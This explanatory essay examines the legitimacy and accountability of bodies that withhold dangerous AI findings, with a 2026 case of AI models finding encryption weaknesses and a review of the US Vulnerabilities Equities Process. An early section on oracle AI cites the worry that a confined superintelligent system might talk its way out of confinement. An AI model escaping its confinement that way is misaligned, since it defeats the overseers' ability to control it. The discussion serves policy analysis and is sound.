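# Who decides which AI discoveries are withheld: the legitimacy and accountability of such bodies

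## What it means to withhold an AI's findings, and what would make that power legitimate

A withholding body is any board, agency, company or group that decides whether a finding reaches the public. Governments run such bodies for military secrets and some patents, and scientists have occasionally set up their own. Artificial intelligence (AI) gives these bodies new findings to consider. A system that can answer hard scientific questions may produce a true answer that is dangerous to publish, as AI models did in 2026 when they found weaknesses in encryption. Someone then has to decide what to tell the public, and when. They are legitimate if they have the right to make that decision, and accountable if others can make them explain a bad one and face consequences for it.

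### Oracle AI

The simplest setting for the problem is an oracle AI, a system built to answer questions rather than act in the world. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the idea as a safety measure. They worried that a machine far more capable than people, with flawed goals, would have great power to direct the future. Restricting it to answering questions is meant to limit the damage, but they found that even this design is hard to control. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, notes that a superintelligent program limited to a text interface might talk its way out of confinement.

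Confinement limits what the machine can do with its knowledge, but not what people can do with its answers. Even if the confinement works and the answers are honest, whoever reads an answer may publish it, sell it, give it to an army, use it themselves or keep it secret.

An oracle's finding is also harder to keep secret than a scientist's, because anyone with a comparable system can ask the same question and may well get the same answer. Withholding the finding therefore only delays others from learning it, and the length of the delay depends on how far ahead of its rivals the system is. Many current systems are not strictly oracles, since they also write and run programs, but their findings raise the same problem.

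### Information hazards and the two errors

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classifies these hazards partly by how the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough to guide a capable developer. An attention hazard arises when someone singles out an especially potent danger from the many already in print.

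These distinctions help a withholding body judge what an edit can achieve. Cutting the technical details from a paper removes the data hazard but leaves the idea hazard. Clumsy suppression adds an attention hazard. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

A body that decides whether to release AI findings can be wrong to withhold one. In a hypothetical case, an oracle AI asked about a fatal childhood disease finds a way to carry a drug past the human body's defences. The disease kills 20,000 children a year and the method would save them all, but an attacker could use it to deliver something lethal. If publication creates a 1% chance of an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths, half the number the disease kills in a single year. Keeping the method secret would be a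 wrongful withholding, meaning that release would have done more good than harm.

If the chance of an attack is 50%, the expected toll is 500,000 deaths, as many as the disease causes in 25 years, and by then doctors may well have found another cure. Publishing would be a wrongful release, one that does more harm than good. When the chance is somewhere in between, delaying publication can be better than either publishing immediately or withholding the finding indefinitely. If the chance is 5%, and a year's work on a defence would cut it to 1%, waiting a year prevents 40,000 expected deaths from an attack, while the disease kills 20,000 people.

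Members of the deciding body wouldn't know these numbers. They would be guessing whether the risk was nearer 1% or 5%, and the right decision changes somewhere between the two. They would also be more likely to be blamed for releasing a finding than for withholding one. After an attack, investigators could trace the method to the people who released it, but the parents of a child who died for want of a secret cure would never know that there was anyone to blame. A body that cares about its reputation will therefore lean towards withholding, even if its members are conscientious.

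### A power of censorship

A scientist who decides not to publish her own result restrains only herself. A body that can stop others from publishing, or that controls the only system able to produce a finding, decides what everyone else may know before outsiders can contest the decision. Lawyers call a government order that forbids publication in advance a prior restraint. Courts and newspapers can usually correct a bad official decision because critics can examine what the officials examined. When a finding is withheld, critics cannot see the document they would need to show that the decision was wrong.

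Bostrom points out that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's remark that for many insiders access to classified information "is the chief source of their power". A company's review board might learn from its own AI that one of the company's products is unsafe, and withhold the result by labelling it hazardous. That would be capture, which occurs when a body's decisions serve the interests of a state, company or profession it should be independent of.

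### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint by one body also achieves little if others can publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group of agents who care only about the common good, each able to take a step that would significantly affect all the others. When each acts on their own judgement, the step is taken more often than it should be, because every agent's estimate of the consequences contains some error, and the one who goes ahead is the one who errs most towards optimism. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, opens by comparing this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who has overestimated the item's value.

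If ten laboratories independently make the same harmful finding, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a safe one, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This is true even if no laboratory is careless or selfish. The chance falls towards 10% if the laboratories rely on the same evidence and advisers, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists leaks about weapons technology among its examples of the unilateralist's curse. It suggests that members of a group decide jointly, talk to one another before acting, or adopt a norm of deferring to the rest. It is doubtful how well that would have worked in the past. A reply titled *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not support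 their principle of conformity. Galileo, for example, published against the judgement of the authorities. The curse is a good reason for publishers to consult one another, but a much weaker reason to trust whatever the group decides. The opposite problem arises where any single member can block a release, because the most pessimistic member then decides and the group withholds too much.

### Tests of legitimacy

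*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy that also apply to a body that withholds AI findings. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. If it has the right, people have reason to follow its rules even when they don't think a particular rule is good. A withholding body depends on this more than most institutions do, because it will often have to ask people to comply when it cannot show them the evidence.

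Buchanan and Keohane were writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, which no single electorate controls. They argue that the consent of states cannot by itself make such a body legitimate, because many states are tyrannies with no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democracies is better but leaves out everyone who lives elsewhere, and there is no global democracy. A board that rules on dangerous findings faces the same problem, because a new weapon or cure can affect people in every country.

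Their alternative, which they call the complex standard, keeps the continuing consent of democratic states as a presumptive requirement and adds three tests of conduct:

- minimal moral acceptability: the institution does not persist in violating basic human rights;
- comparative benefit: it provides goods that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do significantly better;
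- institutional integrity: what it does matches its stated procedures and goals.

Outsiders must also be able to find out whether the institution meets the criteria for legitimacy. On this account, accountability requires standards, the information needed to apply them, and the ability to penalize those who fall short. The institution must also be accountable to the right people. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. A company board that answered only to shareholders would have the same defect.

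A body that withholds findings has trouble meeting the demand for information. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently refuses outsiders the information they need to judge it, much as a buyer suspects a used car when the seller won't let a mechanic inspect it. They allow exceptions, but they presume openness because they believe further public discussion can fix the problems caused by too much transparency. That reasoning fails when the published finding is a usable weapon, because discussion can't undo its release. Their standard therefore needs to be supplemented with work on decisions made partly in secret.

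Norman Daniels and James Sabin (1997), in *Limits to Health Care*, considered health insurers that refuse to pay for a treatment. Patients and insurers will never agree on every refusal, so Daniels and Sabin looked for a procedure that the losing side could accept as fair. Their procedure, accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions. The insurer must make its decisions and reasons public. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. People must be able to challenge decisions and have them revised when new evidence appears. Someone must enforce the other three conditions. A body that withholds AI findings can meet most of these conditions in private, with reviewers it trusts to see the finding. It cannot fully meet the publicity condition, because a complete statement of its reasons might disclose the hazard.

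Democracy requires publicity, yet some policies that citizens want would fail if officials carried them out in the open. Thompson (1999) addressed this conflict in *Democratic Secrecy*. Thompson's case for secrecy, as *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* sets it out, has two parts. The first is necessity, which is weak on its own because any autocrat can plead it. The second is "second order publicity about first order secrecy": citizens openly debate and settle what kinds of things officials may keep secret, even though they never see the particular secrets. For AI findings, a legislature could debate in public whether a board may hold back medical results, for how long and on what evidence of danger, without hearing about any particular result.

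This works only if people know that secrets exist. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) builds on a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. A secret is shallow if an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work but not what was said, and deep if she doesn't know the meeting took place. State secrets fall somewhere between these extremes, and Pozen places them by how many people know of them, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they know it. Who knows can matter more than how many know, because a few government lawyers who learn of a spy agency's plan may object on grounds that the agency's own staff would never raise.

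Most of the usual remedies do not work against deep secrets. A freedom of information request has to describe the records it seeks, and a lawsuit needs something to sue over, so neither is much use to people who do not know there is anything to look for. Pozen would instead require officials to disclose the types of action they have taken, their reasons and their legal authority, but not the particulars. A more ambitious version is a register of documents on the Swedish model. If even that much cannot be made public, he would have officials tell the legislature, failing that other agencies, and failing that a wider range of people within their own agency.

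For the invented cure, a board might record in a public register that it withheld one medical finding in March and will review the decision within a year. Patients' groups could then press for the review. But the entry is also an attention hazard, since it could prompt rival laboratories to ask their own systems what the board had found. The board can reduce this risk by publishing only yearly totals or by adding the entry some months late, though either step makes the withholding a little more secret. No general rule settles how vague a notice should be, but publishing no notice at all is the hardest form of secrecy to justify.

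### The case for a withholding body, and the case against

The best argument for having such a body is that somebody will decide anyway. Without one, the decision falls to whichever company or research group runs the system. If several groups have the same finding, the least cautious one effectively decides for all of them, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A board with published rules at least makes the decision visible and gives critics someone to address. A board that waits can also release the finding next year, whereas nobody can recall a method that thousands of people have copied. But waiting can also do irreversible harm, because patients whom the finding could have saved may die in the meantime.

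The mistakes of a body that withholds AI findings are hard to catch, because wrongful withholdings leave no public trace. Its members also gain from knowing what others do not, and the secret may last only until another laboratory's system finds the same thing. Bostrom adds that norms of truth-seeking are precious and fragile, and that each convenient exception weakens them, a harm that is not visible in any single decision. He thinks this may be the strongest reason for refusing to restrict knowledge at all. He also holds that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to proceed as though it did not exist, because ignorance is often more dangerous.

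The case against seems decisive for a body that works in deep secrecy, hears no appeals and never revisits its decisions. It is much less so for one that confines itself to findings whose misuse would be severe and hard to defend against, and that has to justify each refusal again after a fixed time. Which kind a given body is depends on its rules and on how it applies them. Six questions bring that out, for a committee of physicists as much as for a company's safety board:

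1. Who sits on the body? One response to information hazards that Bostrom sketches, without endorsing it, would bring in outsiders because scholars are likely to favour their own fields. Pozen's lawyers show what a different profession can notice.
2. By what rule does it decide? Without a stated standard, nobody can tell an error from a difference of opinion, or either from capture.
3. Who can appeal? The author of a finding is the obvious person, but the patients who might have used it have as much at stake and usually do not know it.
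4. When does the decision lapse? A sunset clause, under which a decision expires on a set date unless the body justifies it again, puts the burden on those who want the secret kept.
5. Who may use the finding meanwhile? Withholding from the public is compatible with privileged access for a ministry, an army or the company that owns the system.
6. Who watches the body? The watcher needs access to the withheld findings, independence from the people who withhold them, and some means of making a bad decision costly.

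## Weaknesses in encryption found by AI, 2026

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank payments, private messages and software updates, and it depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In 2026 AI models at two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, found weaknesses in some of that mathematics. The companies told the US government, which warned the public in general terms, and they kept the methods secret. This is the closest real case to an oracle AI whose answer is too dangerous to publish.

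The discovery of a weakness in encryption helps attackers break a system and shows its operators that they need to replace it. But an attacker needs only one working method, while defenders may need years to replace the encryption in every browser, bank and weapon that relies on it.

### The HAWK attack, which Anthropic published

Anthropic had already published an easier finding, an attack on the digital signature scheme HAWK, on 28 July. Computers use digital signatures to check that a website or message is genuine. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards in the US, was considering HAWK as a future standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years without finding the flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, found it in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert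 in that branch of cryptography. The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June, asked academics to check its results, and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. When a notice later went out on NIST's public mailing list, Anthropic released the full method with demonstration code, so anyone could check the work.

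Full publication did little harm because nobody was relying on HAWK yet. Secrecy would not have achieved much either. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack the same scheme by a different mathematical route.

In the July announcement, Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw that immediately affected systems in use. It thought academics, government and industry would all have to help answer that question. Over the following months, the companies and the government dealt with it in private.

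### The private warning and the pause

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes for the US government and protects the government's own secret systems. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, describes private talks between the Trump administration and the leading AI companies that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to the article, they had not cracked it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work.

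Two people told Reuters on condition of anonymity that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). By their account, Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei is less certain that every company complied.

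No official statement confirms the pause. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters' questions, and OpenAI pointed to a joint statement with Anthropic that does not mention a pause. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), The Information had already reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from code-breaking mathematics, and the New York Times had already reported that the NSA had asked for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. These reports make the pause likely, although the outlets may have relied on some of the same people.

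From the summer until late November, this was a deep secret in Pozen's sense. Then rumours spread. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks that much of the early talk misread the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson had predicted that the companies were almost certainly withholding major discoveries and that some of these would break encryption in use. By the last weekend of November, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase felt obliged to tell customers that it had seen no specific evidence of a practical threat.

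### From rumour to announcement

Part of the confusion came from a second set of findings, which Anthropic did publish. They concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of post-quantum cryptography. This is newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most older encryption. Anthropic showed the findings privately to several cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack, and that the company saw no real-world risk in it.

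On 29 November, the day before that publication, news broke that a group of cryptographers had formed to review advances of this kind. Many people took the group's existence as a sign that something terrible had happened.

On 2 December, NSA (2026) told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some encryption in use, and called these discoveries, together with the older worry about quantum computers, "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a calmer joint statement, saying they had found no "immediate and widespread threat". Neither statement named a company or an algorithm.

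Robinson (2026), in *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed*, points out that both versions can be true, because a weakness may be serious for information that must stay secret for decades without putting everyone at risk this week. But the agencies did not explain this, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Late that night, eight large technology companies, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, urged everyone to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible.

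On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it was confident in its post-quantum standards and called for a faster transition. Its reassurance covered the research "reported by Anthropic". In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Christopher Soghoian (2026), an independent cybersecurity expert, takes this phrase to mean the published lattice papers and not the secret findings. Soghoian also noticed that NIST had not linked the statement from its home page or news pages.

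In a joint statement on Saturday, 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They also announced that they would finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

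The companies declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had an obvious reason to withhold the methods, but without the dates the public cannot tell how long people went on trusting weakened encryption before the government warned them, or check the companies' claim that they reported to the government promptly. An exact date might help a rival judge how quickly such findings can be made, but a rough one, such as the quarter of the year, would reveal little.

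### Guesses about what is broken

Experts worked out a probable answer despite the official silence. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several of their reactions. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography code of the Go programming language, studied which algorithms the NSA wanted replaced. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common form of encryption, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack probably needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Soghoian quotes, had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve was broken. He added that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do.

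These are inferences and hearsay. Robinson notes that the NSA has not confirmed Valsorda's reading. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought that the advisories described a long-term priority, not an emergency, and that people were reading too much into them.

If Valsorda is right, the case shows how hard it is to warn people about a hazard without pointing to it. The NSA could hardly tell operators what to replace without hinting at what was weak. Even that hint is an idea hazard, because rival laboratories with capable models could use it to look for the weakness.

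Vagueness about the findings would have done more harm if no replacement for the older encryption systems had been ready. Post-quantum systems were already due to replace them, so a bank can protect its future messages without knowing what the AI models found. People would need the details to benefit from most other withheld findings. In the example of the secret cure, patients gain nothing until someone tells their doctors the method.

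Even so, Soghoian worries that the lack of detail will push organizations into a panicked upgrade, which would cost more than a planned one and may knock important systems offline. Mallory Knodel, writing mainly about the lattice results in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), blames the commentators more than the people who kept quiet. Knodel argues that everyone should have waited for the disclosure, and that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. This works well when disclosure is two weeks away, as it was for the lattice papers, but patience is harder to ask for with the secret findings because no one has promised a date.

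### The cryptographers' review group

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is the nearest thing in this case to an independent board. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity. Most are academics in the United States, Europe and Asia, and a few are from industry. They advise on how to disclose a break in encryption, communicate with the people affected, and plan for systems that can survive such a break.

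Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found nothing on the review group's website about how it chooses cases or whether it has any formal authority. Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, drew attention to the group on social media and then had to explain that it was independent of the company.

CIRG's first piece of work went well. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reported that the new attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far too demanding for anyone to carry out. It advised organizations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption, choose the highest security level they could support, and combine schemes based on different mathematics. CIRG published the assessment two weeks after some of its members first saw the results and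 on the same day as Anthropic's papers, so readers could compare the company's account with an outside one from the start.

But the assessment covers only what Anthropic chose to show, not the secret findings. The group has no power to demand those findings, order their release or stop a company from publishing. Its members asked AI companies to share more, including what they had tried, which systems had withstood attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Failed attacks are useful evidence that a system is sound, and a company that keeps all its cryptographic work secret withholds this evidence along with any weaknesses it found.

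Every member is a skilled technical specialist, but none represents the hospitals, banks or ordinary users whom a bad decision would harm. A few members also list ties to companies with a commercial interest in cryptography. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, but a body with real authority would need a rule for when these members must recuse themselves.

### What the NSA is weighing

Reuters' two sources also described rules that the NSA has drafted and shown to AI companies. As of 7 December they were still proposals. According to the report in Geo News, the agency is considering three measures:

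- People in the AI industry would need US government security clearances to do sensitive work on cryptography.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking.
- Companies would limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The government often asks private employees who work on its secret projects to hold security clearances, but it has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Doing so here would impose the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs.

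Requiring security clearances would burden foreigners most. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve key research for American staff. One source described non-American cryptographers whose own work the government might classify and then forbid them to read. The requirement would also narrow the range of people able to object. As Pozen points out, it matters who knows a secret, and a group of only cleared Americans is less likely to ask what a weakness means for users in other countries.

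Giving the NSA the first look would reverse the order that Anthropic followed with HAWK, when it told the designers first because they could fix the flaw. The NSA has a duty to protect American systems, but it also has a use for unrepaired weaknesses. It may therefore be tempted to delay the warning, and outsiders would not know if it did.

The limits on commercial users are already partly in place. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI announced stronger safeguards to prevent their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Earlier censors could not withhold findings in this way, by preventing them from being made. An independent researcher whose model refuses to look for a flaw will not learn from it whether one exists. The safeguards may well stop some criminals, but they also leave the search for weaknesses to the companies,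 their government partners and anyone with a capable model from elsewhere.

### Who decided, and by what rule

The companies and the government jointly decided to withhold the findings, but neither has explained who had the final say. Both have published accounts of their cooperation, but neither has identified a vote, a committee or a named official that approved the decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described "who sees what when" as a decision for the government, while the joint statement mentions only close consultation.

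No one has published the standard they used to decide which findings to withhold. The companies' choices suggest that they publish a finding unless it puts a system in use at practical risk. Anthropic published the HAWK attack because nobody had deployed HAWK, and the lattice attack requires more computation than anyone could carry out. The secret findings concern encryption that people depend on now. The rule is sensible, and the companies could state it without revealing the findings. Critics could then ask how large the risk has to be, and whether the companies applied the rule in the same way when a finding embarrassed them.

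The legal basis is equally unclear. Robinson describes the NSA's advisory as guidance, not regulation, and no official statement cites a law requiring the companies to keep their methods secret. The reported pause was a response to a request, which is not a prior restraint, so a court may have nothing to review. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next model still has a strong reason to comply. VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also reminded the companies on 5 December that they had committed, in an agreement he called the White House Accord, to act responsibly.

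Soghoian doubts that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If he is right, the only procedure designed for such decisions does not cover the most consequential kind of flaw.

No one has announced a way to appeal. Cryptographers who believe the method should be public, or hospitals that want to know whether their equipment is affected, can write to the companies or the NSA, but they have no right to an answer. Foreign governments have even less standing, although their citizens use the same encryption.

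The decision to withhold the method has no end date either. One natural time to reconsider it would be when most systems have moved to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own migration by mid-2027, and Robinson describes a planned rule that would give federal contractors until the end of 2030. But adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, as the NSA warned, so a method published in 2031 might still decrypt messages from 2026. Because that harm shrinks as old secrets lose their value, it would be better to review the decision at fixed intervals than to leave the date open. An open date could justify secrecy for as long as any recorded message remained sensitive.

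### Who knew first, and who watches

Some people outside the government and the AI companies know more than the public does. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed, that the matter was serious and that he could not yet give all the details. He advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two mainstays of web encryption, were affected. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery but denied any immediate threat.

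Briefing a company like Cloudflare early makes sense, because it can protect many websites at once. But it also gives the company a head start over competitors and customers, and no one has published who received a briefing or how the government and the AI companies chose them. Soghoian understands that those who know have sworn to keep quiet and risk losing access to the most important event of their careers if they talk. Such a threat is an effective way to silence the people best qualified to criticize the decision.

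The warnings also affected financial markets. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Hours after the NSA's announcement, the owners of four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year moved 50 bitcoins from each to more modern addresses. Anyone who knew of the announcement beforehand could have made a large profit. These reports contain no sign that anyone did, but a body that withholds market-moving findings needs a rule against trading on them and a record of who knew and when.

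The NSA is the most important privileged user. The official statements do not bar it from using the weaknesses to read foreign communications before the world has finished replacing the old encryption. Soghoian also raises the possibility that the agency had known about the weaknesses for years. He has no evidence for this and says only people with access to classified information could settle it. If it had known, the expensive rush to upgrade might have been avoidable.

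Clayton is responsible for the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and also leads the administration's task force on advanced AI, so the same official has authority over the agency and a stake in the arrangement's success. None of the official statements mentions an inspector, court or congressional committee that has examined the findings and the decision to withhold them.

### Whether the government should decide

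Altman argued for government control in a podcast broadcast on 6 December. He called encryption a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it, and described research into code-breaking as a "huge national security issue". His argument has considerable merit. Voters did not choose the heads of AI companies, who also compete with one another and profit from announcing breakthroughs. The government may know what foreign codebreakers can do, and it can order its own agencies to upgrade. However, a strong interest in the outcome is also a common reason to have someone else decide. The argument supports a decision by a government that answers to the public, but a secretive agency with its own use for broken codes made most of the reported decisions in this case.

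The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, is more concerned about restrictions on research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer coordination between AI companies and security agencies, and accepts that disclosure may have to wait while defenders prepare. She objects to slowing discovery, because encryption earns trust by surviving attacks and because adversaries will keep looking for weaknesses. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument with approval in their joint statement, although according to Reuters both had stopped the research she wants to continue.

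Her objection is much stronger against the pause than against keeping the methods secret. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. Defenders could also have spent that time learning which other systems were weak.

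The best reply is that, as VandeHei reports, some intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A pause leaves fewer findings to steal, so it is safer if the companies' security is poor, but more harmful if their rivals are about to make the same discoveries anyway. Officials may have good information on both points, but they haven't shared it. A short pause while the companies improved their security would be easier to defend than one with no announced end.

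Soghoian objects partly on practical grounds. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters, predicting that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. He also wants people outside intelligence and national security to have a say in whether a vulnerability stays secret, since the whole economy bears the risk. A few cleared outsiders, such as a cryptographer from the review group, a hospital's security chief and a consumer advocate, could examine the evidence and publish whether they agreed, without revealing how an attack works.

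VandeHei is the most favourable of these commentators, calling the government's handling "smart, proactive thinking". The result so far supports that view. The agencies warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, the companies kept the dangerous details back, and a replacement was available. Yet the same article compares the NSA's hidden role to "a secret regulatory regime" and finds no clear reason why the administration conceals it. Outsiders can credit the agency for its December warning, but they have no way to judge its decisions about the models it held back.

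## Software flaws: who is told first, and by what rules

Flaws in ordinary software are far more common than breaks in encryption, and the United States has a written procedure for deciding whether to reveal them. It applies to zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had zero days to fix. An intelligence agency that finds one in a popular phone can keep it secret and use it to read a suspect's messages. But until the maker learns of the flaw, every phone of that model, including those of the agency's own officials, remains exposed to any criminal or foreign spy who also finds it.

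Most security researchers accept a short period of secrecy while a software maker prepares a patch. The dispute is over flaws that a government keeps secret for its own use, sometimes for years, without telling the maker. The government can't protect only its own side, because a patch that fixes its officials' phones also fixes a suspect's.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

American agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" are the interests different agencies have in a flaw. The government created the process in 2010 and kept its existence classified until 2014. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the White House published an unclassified charter in November 2017, after the government lost control of classified hacking tools and attackers used them in large attacks.

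Under that charter, ten departments and agencies sit on the review board: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, serves as the secretariat. It receives each submission, circulates it and keeps the records. Few agencies have more use for secret flaws, so its role raises a conflict of interest. If a flaw is in a cryptographic function that the NSA has approved, the NSA takes over the case and submits it to the board itself.

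The cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* sets out the steps:

1. The agency that finds a flaw describes it to the secretariat and recommends disclosure or secrecy.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to report how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies cannot agree, the board votes.
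4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to carry it out. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the decision every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign adversaries are using the flaw.

The yearly review resembles a sunset clause, but the board can renew the secrecy as often as it likes. It can also choose an option between full secrecy and full disclosure, such as warning only selected organizations or limiting how the government may use the flaw. An agency that loses the vote can take the dispute to the National Security Council, which consists of senior officials of the same government. The software's maker cannot appeal because it doesn't know about the flaw.

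Under the charter, the board weighs four kinds of consideration: the danger to users, including how widely people use the software and how easily they could patch it; the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations; the effect on relations with industry; and the effect on relations with other countries. Disclosure is the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists for judging the danger. She said that even a software company struggles to find out how many medical devices and banking machines contain its code, so the government can hardly do better.

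An agency can skip the board's review if it buys a flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or receives one from a foreign government under a similar promise, though it must report the exclusion to the board's chair. An agency that wants to avoid scrutiny can therefore buy flaws from contractors instead of finding them itself. The exemption for purchases matters because sellers often want to sell the same flaw to several customers, and they would lose that business if one buyer told the maker. In 2016 the FBI bought a way into the San Bernardino gunman's iPhone and did not disclose the flaw. The Intercept's *Ex-White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016) took the purchase exemption as a warning that the government would disclose none of the flaws it had bought.

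Most of these rules are policy, not law, so a president can change them. *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* reports that the first Trump administration abolished the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2018. The charter published a few months earlier had put that official in charge of the process.

### The latest figures

Congress requires the Director of National Intelligence to report on the process every year, with an unclassified appendix for the public. The latest published figures, for fiscal year 2023, fill less than a page. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws that year. It was considering 29 of them for the first time and had kept the other ten secret after an earlier review. Congress also asked for the number of disclosed flaws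 that software makers have patched, but the agencies do not collect it.

The appendix omits how many flaws the board reviewed, how many it kept secret and how many skipped review. Officials used to claim that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws that went through the process. If that held for the 29 new flaws, the board kept only about three others secret. But ten older flaws were released in one year, which suggests a larger stock, and neither figure covers the flaws that agencies buy. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the appendix, told Zero Day that the public also cannot know how often the agencies that attack networks outvote those that defend them.

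Critics have asked for changes for years. Kenway and Garcia (2021), in *To Patch or Not to Patch*, found too little accountability, transparency and public trust. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, lists calls to give the private sector seats, agree on standards of assessment and shorten periods of secrecy. An outsider with security clearance could at least count the flaws and report whether disclosure was the default in practice.

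### Heartbleed and EternalBlue

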